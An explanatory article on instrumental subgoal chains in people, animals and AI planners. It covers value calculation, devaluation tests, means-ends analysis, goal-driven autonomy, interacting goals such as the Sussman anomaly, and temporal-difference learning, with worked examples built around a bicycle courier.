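# Instrumental subgoal chains in learning agents: how derived goals arise and how deep they go

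## Derived goals and how their levels are counted

An agent is anything that chooses its own actions, such as a person, a rat or a computer program. Agents pursue many things only as a way to get something else. A person who wants food may come to want money to buy it, then a job that pays money, then training for the job. Computer scientists call the money, the job and the training instrumental goals or subgoals, while psychologists more often speak of means and ends. An instrumental subgoal chain is a series of such goals in which each one serves the one before it.

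A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A derived goal, also called an instrumental goal, is something it pursues because it helps with another goal, called its parent goal. In the example, food is the terminal goal, although philosophers dispute whether anything is strictly terminal. Money is a derived goal whose parent is food, and the job is a derived goal whose parent is money. The step from a derived goal to its parent is called a link.

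It is often hard to tell from a single choice whether an agent pursues a goal for its own sake or derives it from another goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health, in which case she would rather have a healthier ice cream. An agent will usually accept a substitute for a derived goal if it serves the parent goal equally well.

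### Reward, value and the world model

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from rewards and penalties, expresses the distinction in numbers. Reward is the signal for how good an outcome is in itself. The value of a state is the total future reward an agent expects from that state onwards. Reward usually counts for less the later it comes, and the discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less it counts with each step of delay. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe the usual way of adding rewards up, which is an expected discounted sum:

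V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward in the present state s, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on, and E is the average over everything that might happen. Suppose a meal brings a reward of 10, nothing else brings any reward, γ is 0.9, and each link in the chain takes one time step. Then having money has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, having a job 8.1, and having the training 7.29, even though the reward of all three is zero.

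A state can have a high value despite a negative reward. Marklund and colleagues give an example with three states, whose rewards are 0, −1 and a large number M, where the agent can reach M only by passing through the state with reward −1. Similarly, a shift at a dull job can be worth working even though it is unpleasant.

To calculate such values, an agent needs a world model, meaning knowledge of what follows from its actions. In an example from Rigoli's *On the origin of the reward function* (2025), someone in the kitchen believes that opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar with a probability of 0.9. The chocolate has a reward of 10, so opening the fridge is worth 9 before any discounting, even though the fridge itself has a reward of 0.

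An agent can also skip the calculation and use a cached value, which is a value it has stored from past experience, without working out again where that value came from. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) point out in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* that the cached value of pressing a lever is one number that contains no information about whether the lever brings food, water or anything else.

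### Having a goal and behaving as if one had it

An animal may act as if it were pursuing a goal without representing that goal. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018) reports simulations of two planning studies, one with orangutans and bonobos and one with ravens. The simulated learner used only values that it had attached to states and behaviours through reinforcement, yet it reproduced the key patterns in the animals' results. Those results therefore do not prove that the animals planned, although they may have.

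*The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* (2014) sets out a common standard in neuroscience for goal-directed choice. The agent must know what its actions bring about in the present situation, and it must select them using an internal representation of the outcome it desires. Abel and Ho add that a practical sign of such a representation is that the goal combines with new knowledge. A runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching prevents injuries will begin to stretch, without first needing a reward for it. Similarly, if shops stop taking coins, a person who wants food will get a bank card, while someone who has only learned the routine of handing over coins will keep offering them.

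This standard is strict, and some derived goals meet only part of it. Rats will learn to press a lever that only turns on a light, if the light used to come before food. Such a rat learns a new action to get the light, so the light is its goal in a looser sense, even if the rat isn't thinking of food. A rat that just repeats the same old movement whenever it sees a familiar lever doesn't meet even this looser standard.

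Some researchers have tried to measure goals from behaviour alone. MacDermott and colleagues define an agent's goal-directedness as how well one can predict its choices by assuming that it maximises some quantity. A mouse that keeps moving towards the cheese in a maze scores high for cheese, while one that wanders at random scores low. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the definition gives odd results where the agent cannot affect the outcome. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good, so wandering looks the same as searching. They also argue that the mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and that one can always describe the goal more finely. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

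The conclusion seems too strong for studying chains. Replacing the cheese with bread distinguishes a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants food. But an experiment cannot pick out the one true goal from an unlimited list, so claims about derived goals are safest when they compare two or three candidates named beforehand.

An agent that completes a subgoal has not necessarily derived it from its main goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move through small grids drawn in text. In one grid, a locked door blocked the way to the goal square and the model had to fetch a key, which it did in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, so that the key had no use, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal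 moves went towards the key. At least part of the model's tendency to fetch the key therefore did not depend on the door. The researchers suspect that the model had absorbed an association between keys and progress in games.

Failures can also mislead us about a model's goals. In other grids, without keys, the same researchers trained a small classifier to read the model's representation of the grid from its internal activity. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the grid the model appeared to represent. Those mistakes seem to result from an inaccurate representation of the grid, so they do not show that the model lacked the goal.

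### Actions, links and divisions

People who call a plan long or deep may mean any of three quantities. The number of actions is how many things the agent does from start to finish. Chain length is the number of "in order to" links between a derived goal and the terminal goal, which the agent wants for its own sake. Nesting depth is how many times one must divide a task into parts, and those parts into smaller parts, to reach actions the agent can carry out directly.

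A bicycle courier, for example, earns a daily wage and spends it on dinner. The whole task divides into earning the wage and having dinner. Earning the wage divides into fetching the parcels, delivering them and signing off. Fetching the parcels divides into two actions, cycling to the depot and loading the bag, and delivering them divides into twelve actions, one for each parcel. Signing off is a single action. Having dinner divides into four actions: walking to the shop, ordering, paying and eating.

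The plan therefore has 2 + 12 + 1 + 4 = 19 actions. Its nesting depth is 3, because the deliveries appear only after three rounds of division. Its chain length is 2, because the courier does the job to get money and wants money in order to eat. Small changes to the case can change each of the three numbers separately.

| Case | Actions | Chain length | Nesting depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The courier's day as described | 19 | 2 | 3 |
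| Twenty-four parcels instead of twelve | 31 | 2 | 3 |
| Each of the twelve deliveries split into finding the address, ringing the bell and handing over the parcel | 43 | 2 | 4 |
| A one-day training course (one action) before the employer will hire the courier | 20 | 3 | 3 |

The number of links in a plan can differ from the number of divisions because links and divisions are different relations. A link connects a means to the end it makes possible. A job makes it possible to get money, and money makes it possible to eat. A division separates a task into its parts, such as delivering the seventh parcel as part of doing the job. A plan can therefore have thousands of actions but only one link, as when somebody walks a very long way to a fruit tree.

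In the grid with the key, where Arghal and colleagues allowed up to 30 moves, the model needs the key to open the door and needs the door open to reach the goal square, so the chain length is 2. The nesting depth is also 2, because the task divides into three stages (key, door, goal) and each stage divides into moves. The match is a coincidence, since dividing each stage into corridors before dividing it into moves would raise the nesting depth to 3 without changing the chain length.

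Psychological accounts of goals often treat links and divisions as the same relation. *Aiming at a Moving Target* (2017) describes goals as a pyramid of means and ends, in which having a career is above showing that one can handle a high workload, which is above completing tasks A, B and C, and so on down to controlling muscles. A count of the levels in such a pyramid includes both links and divisions, so it will be much higher than the chain length.

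The length of a chain is partly arbitrary. One could lengthen a courier's chain from job to food by inserting "money in the bank" and "cash in the pocket" between them. A reasonable rule is to count an item only if the agent would look for another way to get it when the usual way fails. A courier whose employer goes bankrupt will look for other sources of money, so money counts. If a cash machine is out of order, the courier may pay by card, in which case cash was not a separate goal.

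### Trees and networks

A chain is usually one path through a tree of goals. Some branches of the tree are joint requirements. The courier's job, for example, may require both training and a bicycle, and neither helps without the other. Other branches are alternatives, such as getting food from a shop, a garden or a friend.

Derived goals form a network when a single means serves several goals, as wages do when they pay for food, rent and bus fares. Goal-systems theory, a psychological theory summarised in *Counterfinality* (2018), treats goals and means as knowledge stored in networks of associations. *Comparison of Two Theory-Based, Fully Automated Telephone Interventions* (2014), the plan for a trial on diet, applies the theory to alternative means such as exercise and healthy eating, which both serve health. The theory predicts that people keep up a pursuit less well the more they see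 it as replaceable by another. It uses the term multifinality for a means that serves several goals, and *The Effect of Alternative vs. Focal Identity Accessibility* (2022) reports that the association between such a means and any one of its goals weakens as the number of goals grows.

A means can also damage one goal while it serves another, as chocolate does for someone on a diet. Saving money is a mild example, because money a person saves today can't buy food today.

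In a network of goals, the same thing can be at more than one level. Money that buys dinner is at level 1. Money that pays for a training course is at level 4, because the course serves the job, the job brings in later money, and the later money buys food. This path doesn't loop if the goals are dated, because the money at the start and the money at the end belong to different dates. Although savings usually come last in the example, after training, they are at level 2 on a separate branch, because they replace the job as a source of money if the job is lost.

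### Two routes and the devaluation test

Derived goals arise in two ways. An agent with a world model can plan. It foresees that a shop will not hand over food without payment, so it adopts getting money as a goal, even if it has never held a coin. An agent can also learn from reward. If money has often come before food, the agent stores a value for having money and seeks it without looking ahead to the meal. Daw and colleagues call the first process tree search, because it follows the branching consequences of each action, and the second caching. They argue that an animal benefits from having both, since tree search adapts quickly to change but takes time and memory and adds error with every step it looks ahead, while cached values are easy to use but slow to correct.

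The two routes can ordinarily produce identical behaviour. The devaluation test separates them by making the final reward worthless and checking whether the agent still pursues the means to it. In the typical experiment that Daw and colleagues describe, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food tray to get a pellet. The experimenters then devalue the pellets, either by feeding them to the rats before the test or by pairing them with illness. Finally, they give the rats the lever again, without pellets, and count the presses.

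A rat that plans predicts that pressing will produce a pellet it no longer wants, so it presses less. A rat that relies on a cached value presses as before, because it stored that value when pellets were good and nothing has changed it since. The experimenters withhold pellets during the final stage because a rat that tasted the spoiled food after pressing could immediately correct its cached value, and the two kinds of rat would soon behave alike.

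After moderate training, rats press a lever less if the food it delivers has been spoiled. After long training on one lever for one food, they keep pressing. If they are trained on two actions that earn different foods, they still do less of the one that earns the spoiled food, even after long training.

A good version of the test also rules out the possibility that a full animal is just sluggish. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), the mice had 45 minutes with a flavoured drink before each test. On one day it was the flavour they had worked for, and on another it was a flavour they had received outside training. Mice with little training pressed less after the flavour they had worked for than after the other one, which a general loss of energy would not explain.

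*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (2015) provides direct evidence that the test detects planning in people. In its two experiments, people whose choices during training showed they were using a model of the task were later more likely to stop responding for an outcome that had lost its value.

A drop in responding is easier to interpret than continued responding, because an agent may persist for several reasons. It may not know that the reward has lost its value. Rigoli describes an experiment by Balleine in which rats that had only ever eaten a food while hungry kept pressing for it when they were full, as often as hungry rats did. They stopped after a few trials once the food arrived and they could learn that they did not want it. The agent may also have come to want the means for its own sake. Rigoli notes that a rat that works for a light may want the light itself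 or the food it expects to follow, and that finding out which requires spoiling the food.

In experiments with people, the devaluation itself can fail. In several studies, volunteers ate a snack until they were full, yet many kept pressing keys to earn more of it. Some researchers took this for a habit formed in a single day. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. In their own experiment, which used data from 107 students, an outcome that had earned money during training later cost money. Most of the students adjusted their responses, and three days of training produced no more habit-like behaviour than one day did. Students who had misunderstood the instructions about the change were more likely to persist with their old responses.

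The test is even harder when goals form a network, because a derived goal can then have several parents. A courier who lost all appetite would probably keep working, since wages also pay the rent, so the persistence would not show whether cached values were responsible. To test such a goal, an experimenter has to devalue all of its parents or, as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues did, turn one source of money into a loss while money itself remains useful.

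## How a planning agent derives goals from predicted difficulties

A planning agent can start with one goal, such as getting food, and work out its other goals by using its world model to look for obstacles to the first. The obstacle may be that the agent lacks something now, such as money, or that something may go wrong later, such as losing a job.

### Working backwards from the goal

Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, described an early computer program that set its own subgoals, the General Problem Solver or GPS. Its method, means-ends analysis, compares the present state with the goal and picks an action that would reduce the difference. The action may have preconditions, which are things that must be true before the agent can take it. The program makes each unmet precondition a new goal and treats it in the same way, until it reaches an action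 whose preconditions all hold. In outline:

```
achieve(goal):
    if the goal is already true, return
    compare the present state with the goal
    choose an action that reduces the difference
    for each precondition of the action that is not yet true:
        achieve(precondition)
    add the action to the plan and update the imagined state
```

The line "achieve(precondition)" runs the procedure again with the precondition as the new goal. Each such call adds one derived goal and one link to the chain.

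Suppose a hungry person has no money, no job and no training. They could buy a meal, but a meal costs money. They could earn money by working, but they have no job. A courier firm is hiring, but only trained couriers. They could get trained by taking a course, and if the course is free and open to everyone, they can enrol today. The person derives the goals in the order money, job, training, and then achieves them in the reverse order.

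GPS solved logic problems this way. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces an example in which GPS had to turn one logical expression into another. Near the end, it had reached "(P or Q) and R" and needed "(Q or P) and R". It located the difference in the left-hand part and set a goal of applying a rule that swaps two terms, and the result matched. By then it had worked through sixteen numbered goals.

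People seem to solve many problems in a similar way. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, argues that means-ends analysis can serve as a general description of how human cognition is structured. He adds that the account needs a notion of strength, because people vary in how they solve the same problem and get better with practice.

A lack of knowledge can also produce new goals. Soar, a software model of human thinking, creates a subgoal whenever it gets stuck, according to *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018), a review of programs that choose their own goals. A job seeker who doesn't know which firms are hiring would similarly adopt the goal of finding out.

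### Looking ahead for threats

Working backwards from a goal finds only what an agent must have before it can act. It would never lead a courier to save money, because someone with a wage can buy dinner without savings. To find a reason to save, the courier has to simulate the plan from start to finish and see what could go wrong.

Wilensky (1981), in *A Model for Planning in Everyday Situations*, made this kind of simulation central to PANDORA, a planning program then under construction at Berkeley. One component proposes a plan, and another, the projector, simulates it in a hypothetical world. A third, the goal detector, monitors both the real world and the simulated one, and sets up a new goal when it finds something the planner should prevent or bring about. The program then revises the plan and simulates it again, until the plan is satisfactory or the program gives up and tries a different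 one.

Wilensky's example is a boulder rolling down a mountain. The projector works out the boulder's path, and if it crosses the planner's path, the goal detector sets up a preservation goal, which is a goal of keeping something one already has, such as health or property. The term comes from Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's 1977 book on how people understand stories. In the chapter *Plans*, they explain why people need general planning methods as well as ready-made routines. Someone may have a routine for being stopped by the police for speeding, but nobody can have one for every situation.

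Some preservation goals are not derived from other goals. A person who gets out of the way of a boulder may want to stay alive for its own sake. But protecting savings is usually a derived goal, because savings are only a means to other ends.

The same predicted threat can lead an agent to different goals, because the agent can try to make the threat less likely or less harmful. A courier worried about dismissal could learn to repair bicycles to become harder to replace, or could save enough to live on while looking for other work.

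The goals an agent derives also depend on how far ahead it looks. A person planning only tonight's dinner needs just the price of one dinner, which they could borrow from a friend. If they simulate the next month, they predict being hungry every day, and a job then looks much better than a series of small loans. In an earlier memorandum, which Auxier summarises, Wilensky used the term "goal subsumption" for bringing about a state, such as having a job, that makes a recurring goal easier to fulfil.

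### The example worked through

The table below combines both methods. It assumes that the training course now charges a fee, which adds two more levels.

| Predicted difficulty | New goal | Parent goal | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop wants payment and the person has no cash | Money | Food | 1 |
| The person has no employer to pay a wage | Job | Money | 2 |
| The firm only hires trained couriers | Training | Job | 3 |
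| The course charges a fee | Money for the fee | Training | 4 |
| The person has nothing to pay the fee with | Loan | Money for the fee | 5 |
| The firm may dismiss the person | Savings | Money | 2 |
| A thief may take the savings | Bank account | Savings | 3 |
| The bank requires an identity card | Identity card | Bank account | 4 |

Dismissal and theft are threats, while the other six difficulties are unmet preconditions. The agent can alternate between the two methods within one branch. For example, it foresees a theft, decides to open a bank account, and then works backwards from the account to the identity card it requires.

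An unmet precondition is certain to block a plan, but a threat may never occur. A person without money will definitely fail to buy the meal, while someone who saves for thirty years in case they lose their job may never need the savings. The value of a goal that guards against a threat therefore depends on how likely the threat is.

These goals are only as useful as the agent's world model is accurate. A person who has never heard of couriers losing their jobs will see no reason to save. Someone who wrongly believes that the firm requires training will take out a loan and sit through a course they don't need.

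### Programs that change their own goals

In classical computer planning, a human supplies the goal and the program cannot change it. More flexible agents keep reasoning about their goals and change them if necessary, which Aha calls goal reasoning.

Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, introduced a widely used version called goal-driven autonomy. The agent makes a plan, predicts what each action will lead to, and then goes through four steps as it acts:

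1. It compares what it observes with what it predicted.
2. If the two differ, it looks for an explanation.
3. It forms a goal in response to the explanation.
4. It decides which of its goals to pursue next, and may drop or postpone the others.

Molineaux and colleagues tested the idea with a program called ARTUE in a simulator that the US Navy uses for training. They report that ARTUE performed well and that every component contributed. Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, describe a typical case from the same simulator. A ship is carrying cargo when the first signs of a storm appear. The agent adopts the goal of sheltering the ship and resumes the delivery once the storm has passed.

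Much of the foresight behind ARTUE's goal of sheltering the ship from a predicted danger was human. The agent relied on expert-written rules that matched situations with suitable goals, and it could not respond properly to situations the rules did not cover. Powell and colleagues therefore built a version that learned which goals to choose by asking an expert. For the tests, they replaced the expert with a program that answered automatically. The learner reached 90% of the original ARTUE's performance after 5 practice trials in a submarine hunt and after 15 in a scenario with a storm and an iceberg. Without corrections, it sometimes failed catastrophically.

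This learner stores a connection between signs of a storm and sheltering. Like a cached value, the connection doesn't include the reason for sheltering, which is that a storm could sink the ship and its cargo. Powell and colleagues note that the learner could also mistakenly connect sheltering with the position of a helicopter. Some of the goals in the simulator are not derived from the agent's task. For example, helping another ship in distress does nothing to deliver the cargo.

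A planner with a good enough simulation may not need such rules. In later work with a simulated navy ship, a planner that predicted what hostile ships might do began to patrol around the cargo ships it was protecting, although nobody had programmed it to. It chose the actions that did best across its simulated futures. An observer would describe the result as a patrol, but the planner had no separate goal of patrolling.

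An agent also has to decide which surprises require a new goal. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues define a problem as an anomaly that the agent must respond to if it is to meet its goals, and point out that ARTUE had no formal test for this. If it unexpectedly rains on a courier's day off, the courier's model was wrong but no goal is in danger. A broken bicycle chain on a working day puts the courier's wage at risk, so it requires a new goal. Under this definition, the new goal is derived, because the agent adopts it to serve goals it already has.

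Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox (2019) describe agents that keep the explanation that led them to form a goal and use it to check whether the goal is still worth achieving. A courier who saves in case of dismissal could use this check to reconsider how much to save after getting a permanent contract. An agent that makes this check would also do well in a devaluation test, because it would detect when its means no longer led to any of its goals.

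### When to stop deriving goals

The procedure normally ends when the agent reaches an action it can take immediately. Sometimes it never reaches one, so the agent needs other rules for stopping.

One such rule compares a new goal with the goals above it. In the logic problem described earlier, GPS dropped its ninth goal as "No easier than Goal 6". The rule stops a program from endlessly replacing one problem with another that is just as hard. It also helps with circular chains of goals. Suppose employers only hire people with experience, and the person can only get experience from a job. Working backwards from the job leads to experience and then back to the job, so the agent should abandon that route and look for another, such as volunteering.

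If every route to a derived goal fails, the agent can reconsider whether it needs that goal and look for another way to achieve the goal above it. Wilensky gives the example of John, who is about to fetch the newspaper when he notices that it is raining. He only wanted the paper for the news, so he listens to the radio instead. Likewise, a person who can't get a loan for the course may find a firm that trains its couriers for free, and then no longer need to pay the fee or get the loan.

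An agent can always imagine another threat, such as the bank failing or the identity card getting lost, so it needs a separate rule for deciding which threats to guard against. A simple rule is to compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it is expected to prevent. Suppose the courier has £1,000 at home and there is a 2% chance that someone will steal it this year. The expected loss is £20, so a bank account that removes the risk for £12 a year is worth having, but a deposit box that does the same for £50 is not.

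Agents also stop deriving further goals because they have limited time and memory. *The AI alignment problem as a consequence of the recursive nature of plans*, an online essay, imagines a tree of twenty levels for an ambitious goal and argues that nobody could remember it all, so a person has to focus on the goals closest to action and forget many of the ones above. Planning in stages is often sensible, for example enrolling on the course this week and thinking about where to keep savings only once there are some. But a person who has forgotten why they wanted something may not notice when the reason disappears.

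### When derived goals undo one another

The pseudocode above handles preconditions one at a time, which works only if achieving one doesn't undo another. The best-known counterexample, now called the Sussman anomaly, comes from Gerald Sussman's work on HACKER. *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman, 1973) describes HACKER, a program that wrote and corrected its own procedures.

There are three blocks. C is on top of A, and B stands next to them on the table. The agent must get A on top of B and B on top of C, and it can only move a block that has nothing on it. Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, explains what happened when STRIPS, a planning program from 1971, tried to achieve the two goals one after the other:

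1. It moved C to the table to free A.
2. It put A on B, which achieved the first goal.
3. It took A off B again, because it had to free B before moving it. This undid the first goal.
4. It put B on C, which achieved the second goal.
5. It put A back on B.

Three actions would have been enough: moving C to the table, putting B on C, and putting A on B. If the agent starts with the second goal and puts B on C, A ends up under both of them, and the agent has to take the tower apart to reach it. Tate notes that this order leads to an even longer plan.

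Neither order works well because the shortest plan switches between the goals. Moving C is part of getting A onto B, but the agent has to put B on C before it can usefully put A on B. In *CS 540 Lecture Notes*, Dyer calls a program that can mix steps this way an interleaving planner.

HACKER partly remedied this by keeping track of the goals it had achieved and detecting when an action was about to undo one. It then tried the goals in the opposite order, ran into the same conflict, and ended up with the same five actions as STRIPS. Tate's own program, INTERPLAN, also tried both orders, but after both failed it identified the precondition that had caused the conflict, freeing A, and moved it ahead of both goals. This produced the three-action plan.

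STRIPS could repair the damage by putting A back, but some damage is permanent. Tate mentions swapping the contents of two registers, which are small stores in a computer's processor. Copying the second value into the first register permanently erases the first value, so the program has to save that value somewhere else beforehand.

The courier in the running example can likewise derive the goal of saving money from a clash between two goals, without any fear of dismissal. Suppose the courier, who is badly paid, wants to eat every day and also wants to take a full-time course for a better job. Planning only for food would mean keeping the job, which leaves no time for the course, and planning only for the course would mean quitting, which leaves no money for food. A better plan is to work and save for some months, then quit and live on the savings while training.

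Pollock, in *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents*, treats such interference as a basic problem for any agent that works backwards from several goals, because it usually has to plan for each goal separately and then combine the plans. Wilensky argues that most everyday goals are easy to plan for and that the difficulty lies in how they interact. Some interactions are helpful. Someone who needs nails and a hammer should make one trip to the hardware shop, but a planner that handles the two purchases separately would go twice.

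### Goals formed from conflict

In Wilensky's model, a conflict between goals creates a new goal of resolving the conflict. The planner first looks for a ready-made solution, such as a raincoat for someone who has to go out but wants to stay dry. If it finds none, it tries another plan, such as sending the dog to fetch the newspaper. It can also change the circumstances, as when someone who is ill asks to postpone a meeting. If all of this fails, the planner compares the value of the goals and gives up the less valuable one, or achieves it only in part, for example by running through the rain. This last step assumes that the planner can measure all its goals on a single scale.

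The goal dynamics model, a recent proposal about human development, gives conflict a much larger role. According to the model, infants start with a few simple needs, including closeness to a caregiver and exploration, and none can be satisfied for long. An infant in its mother's arms soon wants to explore, but once on the floor it soon wants to be held again. Switching between the two never resolves the conflict. Eventually the infant finds that a smile from across the room can partly replace being held, so it can explore and feel close to its mother at the same time. Seeking the smile becomes a new goal, and further conflicts lead to more abstract goals, such as praise, good grades and acceptance by society.

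This would explain why many long-term goals serve several needs at once. A courier who wants both a higher income and more time with family might come to want a promotion to dispatcher, which has better pay and regular hours. The model also makes the testable prediction that new goals should appear at the ages when conflicts between needs are strongest.

Derived goals can also arise without conflict. The hungry person in the example had a single goal and still came to want money, a job and training. And a lasting conflict doesn't always produce a more abstract goal. People can't eat while they sleep, and both needs return every day, but most people just alternate between the two.

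The model also differs from Wilensky's in how the agent looks for a solution. Wilensky's planner reasons about the cause of the conflict and simulates the alternatives, whereas the infant tries things out, copies others or is taught, and keeps what works. The infant doesn't need to predict that a smile will help, because the smile has gained its value by repeatedly accompanying the comfort of being held.

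## How learning from reward gives value to means

An agent that learns from reward comes to value a means that has regularly preceded something good, even if it doesn't know why the means is useful. The same process can build a chain, because a means that has gained value can pass some of that value to whatever regularly precedes it.

In psychology, a conditioned reinforcer is a once neutral thing that an animal works for because it used to accompany reward. For example, rats will press a lever to turn on a light that used to accompany reward. Temporal-difference learning, a part of reinforcement learning, is a precise account of how such things gain their value.

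### The temporal-difference update

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, described the general method and proved that it works in certain special cases. Earlier programs, such as Arthur Samuel's checkers program, had already used versions of it. Another forerunner was John Holland's "bucket brigade", in which each rule in a chain passed credit back to the rule that had triggered it.

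The simplest version corrects the value of a state as soon as the agent has moved on to the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is the state the agent has just left, such as having a job.
- s′ is the state it has just reached, such as having money.
- V(s) and V(s′) are the agent's current estimates of the values of the two states.
- r is the reward it received on the way from s to s′.
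- γ is the discount factor.
- α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each experience changes the estimate.
- The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old value on the left.

The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, or prediction error. It is the newer estimate, r + γV(s′), which includes one step of real experience, minus the old estimate, V(s). If things turn out better than the agent expected, the error is positive and V(s) rises. Because the reward r and the discounted value γV(s′) are added together, reaching a state with a high learned value raises V(s) just as a reward would.

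The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the example of a driver who leaves the office expecting to be home in 30 minutes. After 25 minutes the driver is stuck in traffic and expects to need another 25. A method that learns only from final outcomes could not correct the original estimate until the driver got home, but temporal-difference learning raises it towards 50 minutes immediately. Using a later estimate to correct an earlier one is called bootstrapping.

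Values must also influence what the agent does, and an agent without a world model can't predict which action leads to a valuable state. One solution is to learn a value for each action in each state. Another is to divide the agent into a critic, which learns the values of states, and an actor, which chooses actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that produce a positive error. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, note that the critic's error acts as conditioned reinforcement for the actor, since it evaluates an action immediately even when the reward is distant. For example, if having a job has a high value, a successful application makes the agent more likely to apply for jobs again, even before it receives any wages.

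### A worked example with three links

Suppose an agent applies for work, gets a job, earns money and spends the money on food. Only the food gives a reward, which is 1. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the learning rate α is 0.5, and all values start at 0. Every application succeeds, and each run through the chain is one episode.

| After episode | Applying | Job | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
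| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.405 | 0.731 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first episode, the error is 0 when the agent moves from applying to the job and from the job to money, because it receives no reward and all the values are still 0. When it spends the money on food, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the value of money rises by half the error, to 0.5.

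In the second episode, the step from the job to money produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the value of the job rises to 0.225. The agent receives no food at that step, so the increase comes entirely from the value that money gained in the first episode. In the third episode, the value of applying rises in the same way, by 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.101.

Value therefore moves back only one link per episode. The agent goes through the whole chain in the first episode, but it learns a value only for money. With a learning rate of 0.5, money reaches half of its final value after one episode, the job after three and applying after five. Each further link adds two episodes, so a state ten links from the food would need nineteen episodes to reach half of its final value.

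In the limit, each link away from the reward also multiplies value by 0.9, as in the earlier example with a meal worth 10. Money keeps its full value here because the agent receives the reward when it spends the money, whereas in the earlier example eating was a separate state one step later.

An agent that has learned one chain can extend it quickly. Suppose the value of having a job has reached 0.9 and the person tries a recruitment agency for the first time. On the day the agency finds them a job, the value of going to the agency rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405, although they haven't earned anything yet. A method that updates values only after the final meal would learn nothing that day.

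Animals can also learn about a new cue from one that already has value. *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning* (Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues, 2022) describes this as second-order conditioning. For example, experimenters first pair a light with food, then pair a tone with the light without giving food. The animals begin to respond to the tone as well, even though food has never followed it.

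The Rescorla-Wagner model, an influential older theory, cannot explain this result. As *SSCC TD* points out, that model learns from the difference between predicted and actual outcomes, and cannot transfer value along a series of stimuli. Temporal-difference learning can explain the result, because the light's value is enough to produce a prediction error after the tone.

The update also predicts that the tone will eventually lose its value if no more food arrives, because the light will lose its value too. With the same α and γ as before and a light that starts at 1, the tone's value rises to 0.45 on the first trial but falls to 0.225 by the end of the fourth. Gostolupce and colleagues report that responses to such a cue weaken over many trials. Sometimes the animal learns that the tone means no food is coming. The simple update doesn't predict this, because without punishments it can't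 bring a value below zero.

### Eligibility traces and replayed experience

An agent can learn faster if it keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of the states it has visited recently. Each error then changes the values of all those states at once, with smaller changes for states visited longer ago. At every step the agent multiplies the trace by γλ, where λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1 and chosen by the designer.

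If λ = 0.8 in the worked example, the trace shrinks by a factor of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 at each step. When the agent gets food in the first episode, the value of money rises to 0.5 as before, but the values of the job and of applying also rise, to 0.36 and about 0.26. Without a trace, the value of applying would not reach 0.26 until the fifth episode.

Longer traces are not always better, because they give credit to everything along the way, including things that made no difference. Sutton and Barto compare methods that correct a state's value after different numbers of steps, in a task where an agent wanders at random along a row of 19 states. An intermediate number of steps worked better than updating after every step or waiting until the end of the walk.

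The psychologist Clark Hull proposed something similar for animals in the 1930s and 1940s. He estimated that an action leaves a trace that fades to almost nothing within 30 to 40 seconds. To explain learning over longer delays, he suggested that conditioned reinforcement also passes backwards from the goal. Experiments supported him, because delaying the reward impaired learning less when stimuli during the delay could become conditioned reinforcers. A 40-second trace could not connect a courier's deliveries with a monthly wage, but a running total of earnings on a phone could gain value and reinforce the deliveries before the wage arrives.

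The agent can also store an episode and learn from it again later, which is called experience replay. If it goes through the worked example once and then replays the episode from end to start, updating at each step, the value of money rises to 0.75, the job to about 0.34 and applying to about 0.15. Replaying backwards is efficient because the agent updates each state after updating the one that follows it. If it instead replayed the episode twice in the original order, it would reach the values in the table for the third episode without applying for work again.

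Neither traces nor replay can give value to any of these means until the agent has found food at least once.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

The best-known evidence that brains learn in a similar way concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain nerve cells deep in the brain use to send signals. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from these cells in monkeys that received drops of juice. An unexpected drop made the cells fire in a burst. After many pairings of a cue with the juice that followed it, the cells fired at the cue and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice didn't follow the cue, their firing fell below its normal rate.

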